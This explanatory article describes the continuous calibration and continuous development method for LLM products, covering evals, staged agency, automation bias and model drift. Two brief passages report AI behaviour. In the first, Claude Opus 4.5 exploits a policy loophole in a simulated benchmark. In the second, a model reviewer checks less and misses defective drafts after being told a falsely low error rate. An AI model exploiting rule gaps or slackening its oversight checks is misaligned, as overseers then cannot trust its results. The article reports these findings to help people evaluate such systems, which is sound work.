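# Continuous calibration and continuous development of LLM applications

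## LLM applications and the ordinary software release cycle

Continuous calibration and continuous development (CC/CD) is a method for building products on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and for correcting those products once people use them. Aishwarya Reganti and Kiriti Badam, who had by then helped more than 50 companies with AI products, published it in August 2025 in Lenny's Newsletter, a publication for product managers. A team that follows it goes round a loop of six steps: roughly, it builds a limited version, releases it to a few users, studies what went wrong, repairs that and starts again with a slightly bolder version. "Calibration" here means correcting a product in use by comparing what it does with what people want from it. (Statisticians use the word for something else, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy.)

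Reganti and Badam named continuous calibration and continuous development after CI/CD (continuous integration and continuous delivery or deployment), a widely used way of releasing ordinary software in small, frequent steps. They argue that a new loop is needed because ordinary release practice relies on assumptions about software that stop being true once a language model does part of the work.

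### The parts of an LLM application

An imaginary online shop that sells kitchen appliances has an assistant on its website to answer customers. The assistant is built around a model, a program that takes in text and extends it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The shop pays a supplier such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google for every use of the model. The rest of the LLM application is the shop's own work, and much of that work is giving the model the right text.

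The system prompt is a set of instructions that the application sends with every customer's message, such as to answer briefly, stay on the subject of the shop and never promise a refund. Retrieval supplies facts that the model's training did not cover, such as the shop's returns policy. Before the model runs, a search finds relevant passages in the shop's documents and the application adds them to the prompt. Tools let the assistant act as well as write. The model outputs a request in a set format, say to look up order 4417, and ordinary code carries it out and returns the result. When the application repeats this, with each result shaping the next request until the job is finished, people call it an agent. The shop could also fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples such as a few thousand good replies by its support staff. Fine-tuning changes the model itself, whereas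 a new prompt changes only its input.

Developers can save a trace of every interaction, containing the customer's message, the prompt, the retrieved passages, the tool calls and the final answer. Suppose the assistant quotes a returns deadline that the shop abolished last year. The trace includes the passage that the search fetched, so developers can check whether the document was out of date or the model misstated a current one. They couldn't tell this from the answer alone. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) argues that many agent failures are visible only in this record, which it calls a trajectory. A misreading in the first step can affect dozens of later steps before anything visibly fails.

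An eval is a repeatable measurement of how well the application does its own job. An LLM judge, a language model with a prompt that tells it how to grade another model's output, often does part of the grading. People also use "eval" for the public benchmarks on which suppliers compare their models. Reganti gave an example of the resulting confusion in April 2026 on O'Reilly's podcast *Generative AI in the Real World*, describing someone who had picked a model for a product because it had done well on such a benchmark. A high benchmark score is weak evidence about how a model will handle the shop's refunds.

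### How ordinary software reaches its users

In the classic cycle, a team writes down what the software must do, programmers write the code, testers check it against the specification, the company releases it, and users report bugs, which the team fixes in the next version. Programmers used to combine their separate parts late in this cycle. In *Continuous Integration*, Fowler (2024) recalls a large project at an English electronics company in the 1980s. The programmers had finished writing the code after a couple of years and had then spent several months combining their parts, and nobody knew how much longer it would take.

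Kent Beck developed continuous integration in the 1990s as part of a method called Extreme Programming. All the programmers merge their work into one shared copy of the code at least once a day, and every merge triggers a build, an automatic process that assembles and tests the program. Continuous delivery keeps the newest version fit to release at all times, so the release date becomes a business decision. Continuous deployment removes that decision by automatically releasing every change that passes the tests. Fowler cites the DORA research programme, a study of software teams, which found that the best teams released more often and that their changes failed far less often.

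The ordinary release cycle depends on tests. Each test pairs an input with the right answer, and a single failure stops the release. In Fowler's words, "99.9% green is still red", where green means a passing test. He imagines an imp who can make small changes to the code but cannot touch the tests. If the tests are sound, any damage the imp does will make at least one of them fail. Fowler admits that tests never catch everything, but this standard at least makes sense for ordinary software.

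### One support question, two kinds of test

Before the shop had an assistant, it had a returns page. A function behind the page took the purchase date and the current date and output yes or no, based on the shop's rule that customers may return goods within 30 days. A unit test, which checks one small piece of code, would give the function a purchase date of 1 March and a current date of 5 April and check that the output is no. The result will be the same next year unless someone changes the code.

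Suppose a shop gives refunds within 30 days and repairs or replaces faulty goods for a year. A customer writes to its LLM assistant, "My kettle died after five weeks. Can I have my money back?" There is no single string that the software should return.

The first problem is that nobody can list the inputs in advance. On the returns page, customers picked an order and clicked a button. In an LLM application, the same customer could write that the switch is stuck and there are guests on Sunday, ask in Polish, or never mention money. Reganti and Badam stress that both the users and the model are unpredictable, and a model that handles one wording may fail on the next. *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), a column in IEEE's *Computer* magazine, describes the failures as sparse and subtle. Gaining confidence in the application can require tests on millions of inputs, and usually nobody has written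 down the right answers for them.

Outputs vary too, even when the input does not. For each next token, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and the software normally draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Even at zero, where the software always takes the most probable token, the same question often gets different answers. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, explains why. According to the passage that Willison (2025) quotes, the main cause is variation in how busy the service is. Suppliers' servers process requests in batches, the size of a batch depends on the number of requests arriving, and batch size slightly changes the rounding in the arithmetic.

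*Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) measures this in two small, older models. With the temperature at zero and the prompt repeated exactly, gpt-4o-mini produced distinct outputs in about 24% of runs and llama3.1-8b in about 9%. Most of the differences must have been slight, since the average overlap in wording was 0.89 and 0.97, where 1 is complete overlap. Altering the prompt raised the shares of distinct outputs to 57% and 27%. At a temperature of 0.7, almost every run gave a new answer.

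These figures measure how often answers differed, not how often they got worse. Engineers can address the batch effect directly, and Thinking Machines published code for doing so. But the shop would still have most of its problem even if the assistant always gave the same answer to the same input. A customer who worded the question differently could still get a different answer, and somebody would still have to judge whether it was a good one.

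In software testing, an "oracle" is the way of deciding whether a test has passed. For the returns function, this is a simple check that the output equals the expected value. The kettle question has dozens of acceptable replies, which vary in quality. One might be correct but curt, while another is friendly but leaves out who pays the postage. Huo and colleagues describe correctness for agents as "distributional rather than point-valued", meaning that the same query may produce different and equally acceptable answers from run to run. Acceptability can also depend on the reader, so a product manager and a technical lead may need different replies to the same question.

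A fuller specification would help, but people find it hard to write one. Reganti told O'Reilly that she can tell whether a LinkedIn post will do well but could not write down the rules she uses to judge it. Written rules also miss cases. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, from January 2026, describes a simulated customer service benchmark in which Claude Opus 4.5 was given a problem about booking a flight. The model used a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the test's designers had foreseen, but it failed under the test's rules. A specification would also have to cover whether the airline wants its assistant to use loopholes.

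*When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) warns that suppliers often update their models, sometimes without a new version number. The shop does not control these updates, so its assistant may start behaving differently even though nobody at the shop has changed it.

The shop can test the kettle question with an eval instead of a unit test. The team collects about ten wordings of the question and specifies that an acceptable answer must explain that the 30 days are over, offer a repair or a replacement, and promise no money. Ordinary code checks whatever it can, for instance that the assistant looked up the order and that no refund went out. An LLM judge or a person grades the rest. The team runs each wording five times, and the result is a rate, perhaps 46 acceptable answers out of 50.

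Anthropic's example eval for a refund conversation also combines code checks with an LLM judge. The code confirms that the agent verified the customer's identity and kept the refund under a fixed limit, while the judge grades whether the agent explained the outcome clearly. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), drawing on an earlier survey, describes strict assertions as nearly impossible for LLM applications. That seems too strong, since they work well enough for checking an assistant's actions, such as paying out money, even though they work badly for checking its text.

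A success rate is also harder to interpret than a pass. In Anthropic's example, an agent that succeeds at a task 75% of the time has about a 42% chance (0.75³) of succeeding three times in a row. A drop from 46 to 44 between two versions of the shop's assistant could easily be luck. Someone also has to decide what rate is good enough for release, a decision that an ordinary software team following Fowler's rule doesn't have to make.

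### Continuous delivery for machine learning

Teams that trained their own machine-learning models faced much of this before LLM products existed. In *Continuous Delivery for Machine Learning*, Sato, Wider and Windheuser (2019) adapted CI/CD to such work at the software consultancy Thoughtworks. They started from the premise that a machine-learning application's code, model and training data can each change. A team that keeps versions of only the code cannot reproduce an earlier release or return to it.

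Sato and colleagues demonstrated the method on a program that forecasts sales for an Ecuadorian grocery chain. One tool recorded the data and commands that produced each model, so that another team member could rebuild it. An automatic test then measured the model's error rate and blocked publication if it exceeded 80%, a lenient threshold meant to show how the check works. For serious use, they described shadow models, where a new model receives the same live traffic as the old one so that the team can study its output before promoting it. They also wanted manual approval for some promotions, a prepared way to roll back a bad release, and records from live use that the team could turn into new training data. They accepted that a model's outputs might be hard to reproduce, but held that its release process could still be reliable.

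Their threshold test already resembles an eval, since it sets a pass mark on a score. But a sales forecast is much easier to check than the assistant's answer about the kettle, which has no later figure to compare it with. After a few weeks, the tills show how much the stores sold, and the error is the difference between that figure and the forecast.

LLM applications also lack some of what this method relied on. Sato and colleagues wrote for teams that train a model and can therefore store it and retrain it. The shop rents its model, so it can't archive a copy or see the training data, and it changes the assistant's behaviour mostly by editing the text of the system prompt, the documents and the tool descriptions. (A team that runs an openly available model on its own machines does keep a copy, and a team that fine-tunes a model has training data to manage again.) Editing text is quick and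 needs no data scientist, but a sentence added to the system prompt to stop the assistant promising refunds goes into every conversation, including those about delivery times. Such text also tends to suit one particular model. When Reganti moved her copy of OpenClaw, a personal agent, from Anthropic's model to OpenAI's, she had to rewrite the files that set its behaviour, and the agent seemed to make different mistakes afterwards.

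### The 80-20 flip

Reganti calls the consequence for teams the "80-20 flip". She told O'Reilly that makers of traditional software spend 80% of their time on building and 20% on what happens after. With AI products, they spend perhaps 20% on building and 80% on calibration, which means finding out how people use the product and how well it performs, then using what they learn to improve it. This is an estimate from her consulting work, and she gave no measurements. Her figures for traditional software also fit poorly with what software engineers have long reported about their own field.

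Ordinary software, too, usually incurs most of its cost after its first release. IEEE's *Software maintenance* puts maintenance at 60 to 80% of the total cost of software over its working life. eight2late's *Maintenance matters* (2009) quotes Robert Glass's textbook figure of 40 to 80%, with an average of 60%. According to SWEBOK's *Software Maintenance*, a chapter in the IEEE Computer Society's guide to the profession, more than 80% of maintenance consists of enhancing and adapting the software rather than fixing bugs. The same chapter cites a law that Lehman and others drew from some twenty years of research, that software grows less satisfactory unless people keep adapting it.

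The two sets of figures measure slightly different things. Reganti's describe a team's time, while the maintenance figures cover costs over a whole lifetime, including new features that a team might well count as building. Reganti also partly credits AI coding assistants for the small share of time that building now takes. Suppose a team used to spend 80 days building and 20 days on the work that followed, and a coding assistant cuts the building to 5 days. The split is now 20 to 80, even though the team does no more calibration than before. The ratio is therefore poor evidence that LLM applications need more care after release. The kind of work involved is better evidence. The maintainers of the returns page mostly know what their code does and change it when someone asks, while the assistant's team has to keep finding out what the assistant does.

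This approach could be described as good software engineering with more attention to data, and Reganti largely agrees. In the same interview, she said that a great deal of AI engineering is traditional software engineering around a non-deterministic component, provided that teams look at their data and build evals, "which look very different". She credited traditional developers with thinking about security and scale, and people from machine learning with the habit of looking at data. The argument that release is "just the beginning" also predates LLM products. Norman and Loukides (2020) made it about earlier AI systems in *AI Product Management After Deployment*. They wrote that an ordinary product could pass to a separate maintenance team, but an AI product needed its original developers to stay because running it took the same skills as building it.

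Programmers have long complained of "flaky" tests, which pass and fail with no change to the code. Huo and colleagues point to existing techniques that suit LLM applications. One is metamorphic testing, which checks how answers relate to each other and so doesn't need an ideal answer to compare them with. The shop could send the kettle question twice, once with a polite greeting in front, and check that the assistant offers the same remedy both times.

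Huo and colleagues observe that the tools developers now use to read traces are mostly separate from the test frameworks that check a release. A developer may notice a bad step in a trace and correct it by hand without adding an automated test for it. If a later change reintroduces the fault, the build will still pass.

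## The continuous calibration and continuous development loop, step by step

Reganti traces the loop to a customer support product that her team had to shut down. In the Lenny's Podcast episode *What OpenAI and Google engineers learned deploying 50+ AI products in production* (2026), she recalled that companies under pressure from competitors wanted fully autonomous agents, and that she had built some for a few clients. Such an agent took four or five steps and made many decisions, so the cause of a bad result was hard to find. In the support product, the team kept making hot fixes (quick repairs to a live system), but new problems appeared faster than anyone could count them. Reganti gave no figures and did not name the client.

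She and Badam devised CC/CD in response.

### Agency and control

Agency is how far the application may decide and act without a person's approval. Reganti and Badam argue that any agency the application gains reduces people's control. Staff at the kitchen-appliance shop can discard a reply that the assistant suggests, but if the assistant sends the reply itself, the customer reads any mistake before anybody at the shop does.

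People also lose track of what causes errors. In Reganti and Badam's example, an autonomous support system misclassifies a refund request as a billing question, so it retrieves the wrong procedure and writes a plausible but wrong answer. An eval may flag the answer, but the error occurred two steps earlier, in the classification. If the system had only sorted tickets, someone in the billing department would have noticed the mistake at once.

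The tradeoff isn't strict, because a team can limit the damage without approving every decision. For instance, ordinary code could cap the shop's automatic refunds at £20 and let the assistant decide on refunds up to that amount. Agency can also vary by type of case. On Lenny's Podcast, the pair gave the example of insurers, who must authorise some medical procedures in advance. They suggested that an AI system could approve blood tests and MRI scans while a person still decides on invasive surgery.

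### Three steps before release

The loop has six numbered steps, with deployment between the third and the fourth. Reganti and Badam call the steps before deployment continuous development and those after it continuous calibration.

**Step 1: scope the capability and collect data.** The team starts with a product idea and any records it has of the work. It ends with a narrow first version, a rough plan for later ones and a reference dataset (example inputs with the desired behaviour for each). Each later version adds agency, where an ordinary product plan would add features. A coding assistant might start by completing lines, then write larger blocks for a programmer to review, and finally propose whole changes to the shared code on its own.

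For an application that routes support tickets, each example in the reference dataset contains the customer's message, the correct department and any information that helps to choose it, such as the product or the type of customer. Reganti and Badam advise starting with at least 20 to 100 examples, taken from old logs if there are any and invented if not. Writing them down often reveals that colleagues disagree about what the product should do. At the shop, someone has to decide whether a customer whose kettle stopped working after five weeks should go to Refunds or Repairs. The example also shows that the application will need the purchase date.

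**Step 2: set up the application.** The team uses the scope and the examples to build the simplest version it can learn from. This version must log what the application received, what it returned and what people did next. It also needs control handoffs, which are points where a person takes over from the application or corrects it. If the application sends a ticket about a broken toaster to Deliveries, staff there should be able to pass it on easily, and the log should record the correction. The customer then gets help, and the team gains a correctly labelled example.

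**Step 3: design evals.** The team decides how to score the application and tries the scoring on the reference dataset, which tests both the evals and the application. For routing, the score can be the share of tickets that reach the right department. If the application retrieves internal procedures to help staff, the team checks whether it found what an experienced colleague would have looked up. Reganti and Badam want broad coverage at this stage and warn against polishing the score, since real customers will behave differently from the examples. They accept that some teams will do most of their refining after release, depending on the risk and how many examples they can gather beforehand.

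### Release and calibration

The team then deploys the application to a small group of users and starts collecting live records.

**Step 4: run the evals on live use.** The team now scores real interactions with the evals from step 3. It can score every log if there are no more than 2,000 to 3,000. If there are more, Reganti and Badam suggest using product signals to help choose a sample, such as a rerouted ticket, a thumbs-down or an unusually long conversation.

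Such signals help a team find failures but are poor for estimating how common failures are. A sample full of rerouted tickets will make the application look worse than it is, so the team also needs a random sample to estimate the overall failure rate. Some mistakes also never lead to rerouting. If someone in Refunds receives a repair request and handles it instead of rerouting it, the ticket will appear correctly routed in the log.

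**Step 5: analyse behaviour.** The team reads the low-scoring cases, starting with the departments that score worst. Reganti and Badam's rule of thumb is 20 to 50 poor cases per department. A shop with six departments would have 120 to 300 tickets to read, which would take four to ten hours at two minutes each. For each ticket, the reader compares what the customer wrote, what the application did and how the matter ended. The team then lists the recurring error patterns in a table.

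**Step 6: apply fixes.** The patterns determine the fix, which may be a reworded prompt, a different model, better retrieval or a new component that splits up the task. Reganti and Badam tell the team to keep things simple in step 2 but allow more engineering here, because the team now has evidence of where it is needed. The team can test each attempt without releasing it by rerunning the evals on the stored records. This works well for routing, where each ticket is independent, but less well for long conversations, where a different reply from the assistant would have changed what the customer wrote next.

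Sometimes the eval has given high scores to bad outputs, so the team rebuilds it. Other errors don't need an eval. On Lenny's Podcast, Reganti gave the example of a tool described badly to the model, where the team can just correct the description. That is sensible for a one-off mistake, though the error may return unnoticed, as Huo and colleagues warned.

### From routing tickets to resolving them

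Reganti and Badam's main example takes a support application through the loop in three versions.

| Version | What the application does | What staff do | What the team learns for later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Routing | Sends each ticket to a department | Answer every ticket and reroute mistakes | How customers phrase requests, which departments the model confuses, which information about the customer matters |
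| 2. Drafting | Finds the relevant procedure and drafts a reply | Edit, send or discard the draft | Where retrieval fails, which documents need updating, which requests seem safe to automate |
| 3. Resolving | Answers and closes certain kinds of ticket | Take over when the application cannot finish | Which new kinds of request appear and where people still need to step in |

Routing needs its own version, even though it sounds easy, because large companies' categories are often a mess, according to Reganti. She has seen product lists with "shoes", "women's shoes" and "men's shoes" all on the same level, and more entries for women and for men underneath "shoes". Experienced staff may notice that nobody has updated one of these entries since 2019 and know to ignore it, but this rule isn't documented. This is the best argument for starting low, because even a very capable model can't follow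 a rule that nobody has written down. It is better to discover the missing rule when a mistake only means rerouting a ticket.

In the drafting version, every edit gives the team both the reply the model proposed and the reply a person sent. Reganti calls this getting error analysis "for free". If the assistant drafts a reply offering the kettle's owner a refund and a member of staff changes it to offer a repair, the team has both the mistake and its correction.

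Hospitals have tried something very close to the drafting version, using language models to draft replies to patients' messages. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts from 2023 to 2025. Most used simulated messages or old ones with names removed. In the live trials, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those before sending them. Researchers often measured the changes by edit distance, the amount of text that differs between the draft and the final reply, which is a crude measure of error. Changing "30 days" to "14 days" could correct a serious mistake, yet it counts as a smaller edit than adding a friendlier greeting, which corrects nothing. If a clinician ignores a draft altogether, there may be no correction to learn from.

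The data from each version supports only some of the agency that the next version adds. Accurate routing is no evidence that the model can write a good reply. Good drafts are evidence that it can, but not that it should issue refunds. On the podcast, Badam, who works at OpenAI, described a sequence with smaller steps, prompted by the surges of support requests that followed OpenAI's product launches. The application would first suggest answers to staff, then answer customers directly from help-centre articles, and only later issue refunds or pass feature requests to engineers. This sequence separates sending text from taking action, whereas the third version in the table combines them.

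### When to move on

Reganti and Badam suggest moving to the next version once reviews stop producing surprises. If a team looks at new records every day or two and sees no new kinds of request and no change in how people use the product, further review teaches it little. Reganti and Badam say there is no rulebook for this decision and that it rests on judgement.

A quiet period can also be temporary. They told Lenny's Podcast about a system that looked up policies for a bank's underwriters, who decide on loans and had to work through applications of 30 or 40 pages. For three or four months the underwriters were pleased and reported saving time. Then they began to give it entire applications and ask what earlier underwriters had done in similar cases. The team hadn't built a way to search historical decisions or defined what counted as "similar". Changing the model can also disrupt the calibration,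 as when companies had to move from GPT-4o to GPT-5.

A little arithmetic makes the test more exact. Suppose staff check *n* tickets and find no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, and the tickets are independent of each other, the probability of such a clean run is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this probability falls to 5%. If the true rate were higher, a run with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, this is close to 3/*n* for large *n*, an approximation known as the rule of three.

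So 300 clean tickets still allow an error rate of up to 1%. If the shop receives 10,000 tickets a month, that could mean as many as 100 serious errors, though the true number may be far lower. The shop could probably live with 100 misrouted tickets, but 100 wrong refunds might be unacceptable. To lower the bound to 0.1%, it would need 3,000 clean tickets. A perfect score on a reference dataset of only 20 examples allows an error rate of up to about 14%, even if the examples resemble real traffic perfectly.

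The same formula applies to unexpected kinds of request. If the team lists every kind it knows and the next 300 tickets all fit the list, up to 1% of future tickets could still be of some other kind. A week without surprises is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many tickets the team read.

The assumptions behind the formula matter at least as much as the number. Fifty complaints about one broken-down delivery van are closer to one independent case than to fifty. The small group that received the first release may not resemble the rest of the customers, and tickets in March may not resemble those in the week before Christmas. A single figure for the whole application also hides uncertainty about rare cases. If 1% of tickets concern gas leaks from cookers, a sample of 300 will contain about three of them, and even if the application handles all three correctly, the upper bound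 on its error rate for gas leaks is still 63%. It would be safer to calculate the bound and grant agency separately for each kind of ticket, as in the insurance example.

### Reviewers who stop checking

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice only half, the true rate could still be 2% even when 300 tickets look clean. This matters most for the move from drafting to resolving, because Reganti treats staff using most drafts with little change as a sign of readiness. Staff may be doing so because the drafts are good or because they have stopped reading them carefully.

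Psychologists call the second possibility automation bias, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs and discount information that contradicts them. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system did not flag it. At the shop, an employee might send a draft with the wrong returns deadline, or fail to notice that a customer also mentioned an electric shock.

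A large experiment is directly relevant to the drafting version. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) had 2,784 people in the United States review suggested readings of carbon dioxide emissions from tables in company reports. The researchers controlled which suggestions were wrong. They also varied whether participants who flagged an error had to correct it, whether the first three suggestions were right or wrong, and whether good work earned a bonus. People who had to supply corrections engaged less with the task and accepted more wrong suggestions. The bonus had no consistent effect. Participants' attitudes to AI, surveyed a week earlier, predicted performance better than demographic factors such as age and sex, and sceptics caught more errors.

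Support staff work under similar conditions. They may be able to send a draft unchanged with one click, but to correct it they have to look up the policy and rewrite a paragraph. The comparison is limited because crowdworkers reading emissions tables have no customers to lose and no manager to answer to. The safety report notes that the strength of automation bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are.

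The hospital trials suggest the opposite. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a study by Tai-Seale and colleagues of 10,679 replies to patients in primary care, with drafts by GPT-4. Physicians with access to drafts spent more time reading, saved no time replying and sent longer messages. In the examples, they kept the drafts' pleasantries but changed the substance, so they had plainly not stopped checking. However, they were professionals answering their own patients with a tool that was new to them. The greater worry for a support team is that reviewers will stop checking after hundreds of good drafts in a row.

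Another reason to distrust acceptance as a measure is that programmers often discard suggestions after accepting them, so a log that records only acceptance would overstate the tool's success. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) cites a finding by Sabouri and colleagues that developers readily accept AI suggestions at first but ultimately keep only 52% of them.

Replacing the human reviewers with a model does not remove the problem. In an experiment in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 checked financial drafts written by another model and could look up lines in the companies' statements. It caught none of the defective drafts with no lookups, 32% with one, 48% with three and all of them with nine. When told that the error rate was 3%, though it was actually 30%, it made about seven fewer lookups per draft. If a team tells its reviewer, human or model, that the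 drafts are now very reliable, the reviewer may check less and find fewer errors, which would seem to confirm the claim.

A team can measure how well its reviewers are checking by planting known errors in a few drafts, with a safeguard that stops the errors from reaching customers, and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 24 out of 40, the detection rate is about 60%, and the ceiling on the error rate after 300 apparently clean tickets rises from 1% to about 1.7%. Reviewers could also answer a random sample of tickets before seeing any draft. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which deciding before seeing the AI's recommendation reduced over-reliance. Beck and colleagues point out that two people reviewing the same draft start from the same suggestion and may agree on the same mistake, so a second reviewer helps less than one might expect.

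### Related loops

Most of CC/CD fits a control loop that IBM researchers described in the early 2000s for computer systems that manage themselves. Engineers call it MAPE, after its four stages: monitor, analyse, plan and execute. Software for a website might monitor response times, find that they exceed a limit, plan to add two servers and then start them. In CC/CD, logging and live evals correspond to monitoring, reading poor cases to analysis, choosing a fix to planning, and releasing it to execution. NVIDIA has applied the four stages to one of its own AI assistants.

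The website's loop can run without people because someone has already set a numerical target. The shop has no such number for a good answer about a kettle, and its staff read tickets partly to work out what they want. MAPE also has no stage for deciding how much freedom the system should have, whereas Reganti and Badam organise their versions around that question.

Evaluation-driven development is closer to CC/CD. Xia, Lu and colleagues proposed it nine months before CC/CD in *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (2024), based on a review of 134 academic sources and 27 tools. It builds on test-driven development, in which programmers write a test first and then the code that has to pass it. In their version, evaluation continues after release, draws on monitoring, human judgement and AI graders, and can lead to changes in any part of the agent, from prompts to overall design. They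 also want a running agent to adjust itself in response to evaluation, whereas in CC/CD people choose each fix.

Kang and Wang (2026), in *Registry-Governed Agent Lifecycle*, extend this idea to the decision that CC/CD leaves most open by proposing that a company's central register of agents should control which ones the company promotes or retires, based on evaluation results. The shop could then write down its condition in advance, for example that the assistant may answer delivery questions alone after 3,000 randomly chosen drafts without a serious error. A written condition is harder to relax under pressure to launch, although somebody still has to pick the number and decide which errors count as serious.

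### The evidence for the framework

Software teams have long used logging, testing and failure review. CC/CD adds a staged increase in agency, and the evidence that this works is mainly its creators' experience. The newsletter's introduction credits them with leading more than 50 AI implementations, but neither the newsletter nor the creators list these projects, say how many followed the staged approach or report how they turned out. No published study appears to compare teams that used CC/CD with teams that did not.

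Reganti and Badam also have something to sell. Their $3,000 course, *Building Agentic AI Applications with a Problem-First Approach*, teaches students to build reference datasets, among other things. The page for their Lenny's Podcast interview, *Why most AI products fail*, offers listeners 15% off. They warn that "one-click agents" are pure marketing and that replacing an important workflow takes four to six months even with good data. These warnings are unwelcome to AI vendors, but consultants who charge for long projects have no reason to promise quick results.

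Their cases have other possible explanations. The support agent that Reganti shut down might have failed under a staged approach too, and nobody ran the comparison. She and Badam also cite the coding tools GitHub Copilot and Cursor, which went from completing lines to proposing whole changes, as products that gained more agency step by step. But the underlying models improved enormously over the same period, so the companies would have had good reason to add agency even without a plan of this kind.

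Staging also has drawbacks. While the application only drafts, the company pays for both the model and the people who check it, and the physicians in Tai-Seale's study saved no time on replies. If a task's mistakes do little harm and are easy to reverse, a team might reasonably skip the drafting version and watch the live results closely. The case for starting with little autonomy is much stronger for refunds or medical advice. It rests on how much harm a mistake can do and how many error-free cases are needed to rule out frequent mistakes, so it doesn't depend on Reganti and Badam's 50 deployments.

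## Why a working application stops meeting expectations

A run of 300 tickets without errors is evidence of how the assistant performed while staff were checking them. Later, the supplier may change the model, customers may ask for different things, the shop may change its rules, or the people judging the answers may change their standards. Any of these changes can make the assistant disappoint people even if its code stays the same. They also need different fixes. A new prompt, for example, won't help if the returns policy in the search index is a year old.

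### The model changes

Suppliers often offer a model under both a general name, which points to the newest version, and a dated name, which points to one fixed version called a snapshot. An assistant that uses the general name gets every update automatically.

The best-known measurement of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), compared the March and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When the models were asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84% in March to 51% in June, while GPT-3.5's rose from 50% to 76%. The prompt told the models to think step by step. In March GPT-4 wrote out its working, averaging 638 characters per answer, but in June it averaged 4 characters, enough for a yes or no. The instruction added 24 percentage points to GPT-4's accuracy in March but almost nothing in June, so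 it had stopped working for developers who relied on it.

Some news reports concluded that ChatGPT was getting stupider. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, disagreed in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They distinguished a model's capabilities, which come mostly from its expensive initial training, from its behaviour, which suppliers adjust regularly by fine-tuning. They also found that the first version of the study had tested only primes. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always answered "composite". On their account, neither version could tell primes from composites, and the March version scored higher in the study because every number tested was prime.

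The figures above come from a revised version of the study, in which half the numbers are composite, and they support much of this criticism. The June GPT-4 called almost 99% of the numbers composite, so it was bound to be right about half the time. The March version did somewhat better than guessing, since it recognised about 70% of the composites. Narayanan and Kapoor's results probably differ because they had removed every number with a factor below 30, whereas Chen and colleagues sampled at random and so included many even numbers and multiples of five. The March version seems to have recognised composites with small factors but not those with only large ones.

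In the study's programming test, the share of GPT-4's answers that ran unedited fell from 52% to 10%, because the June version put formatting marks around its code even though the prompt asked for code only. Once the researchers removed the marks, 70% of the June answers passed. The model had become better at programming, but an application that ran its output directly would have broken. James Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*) that it was very difficult to say in general whether either model was getting better or worse.

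Ordinary randomness doesn't explain the changes. On an opinion survey, 3% to 7% of answers differed between two runs of the same GPT-3.5 snapshot, but 27% differed between the March and June snapshots. The shop would struggle to make that comparison after a silent update, because it could no longer run the old version. Willison (2023), a software developer, complained that OpenAI hadn't published proper notes on its changes.

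A snapshot protects the shop only until the supplier withdraws it. Microsoft sells access to many suppliers' models through a service called Foundry. According to *Standalone Underwriting AI vs. AI Built Into the Workbench*, a blog post by FurtherAI, which sells AI to insurers, Microsoft's policy is to deprecate generally available models (give formal notice of their retirement) at 12 months and retire them at 18, but several model families get only 12 months in total.

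Two companies have published accounts of having to switch models. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema et al., 2025) describes Tursio, whose product turns plain-English questions into database queries and calls a model an average of 33 times per question. OpenAI gave a year's notice before shutting down Tursio's original model, GPT-4-32k, and three months' notice for the model Tursio chose next, GPT-4.5-preview. The same prompts that passed all of Tursio's tests on GPT-4-32k passed 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview.

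GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally and inferred less. When a user asked how something had changed "over time", it often left out the instruction to sort the results, which the old model had supplied without being told. GPT-4.5-preview sometimes added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's code couldn't read. The old prompts had been incomplete, but the old model had filled the gaps. Longer prompts that spelled out the rules brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. That score means less than it seems to, because the team rewrote the prompts until the tests passed. Such tests protect only familiar queries, so Tripathi and colleagues built a further 110 questions for future model changes.

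Verint, which makes software for call centres, had an easier time. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026) report in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* that the company has to make such a move about once a year for each affected product, and more than a dozen of its products use LLMs. The product they describe answers questions from supplied documents and handles 5.3 million chats a month. It ran on Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, which was nearing retirement, so the team tried 11 possible replacements. Two couldn't reliably produce the output format the product needed, and a third managed it after the team added examples to the prompt. Otherwise the old prompt worked "surprisingly well", and most of the remaining models gave more correct answers than Haiku had. The team adapted the prompt to one of them by hand and with two automatic tools, but none of the new versions was clearly better than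 the original.

Reganti's experience fits Verint's. She told O'Reilly that tasks such as document processing usually still function after a change of model, while consumer products need more rework because their users care about the model's personality. Tursio's product also did a practical task, yet it broke, perhaps because a database query, unlike a prose answer, has to be exact. The Tursio and Verint results are also closer than they look, because Tursio lost two or three percentage points and Verint's estimates were uncertain by about four or five points in either direction, so Verint could have missed a loss as large as Tursio's. A stronger model can also hide the harm done by a badly fitting prompt, since the total score still rises.

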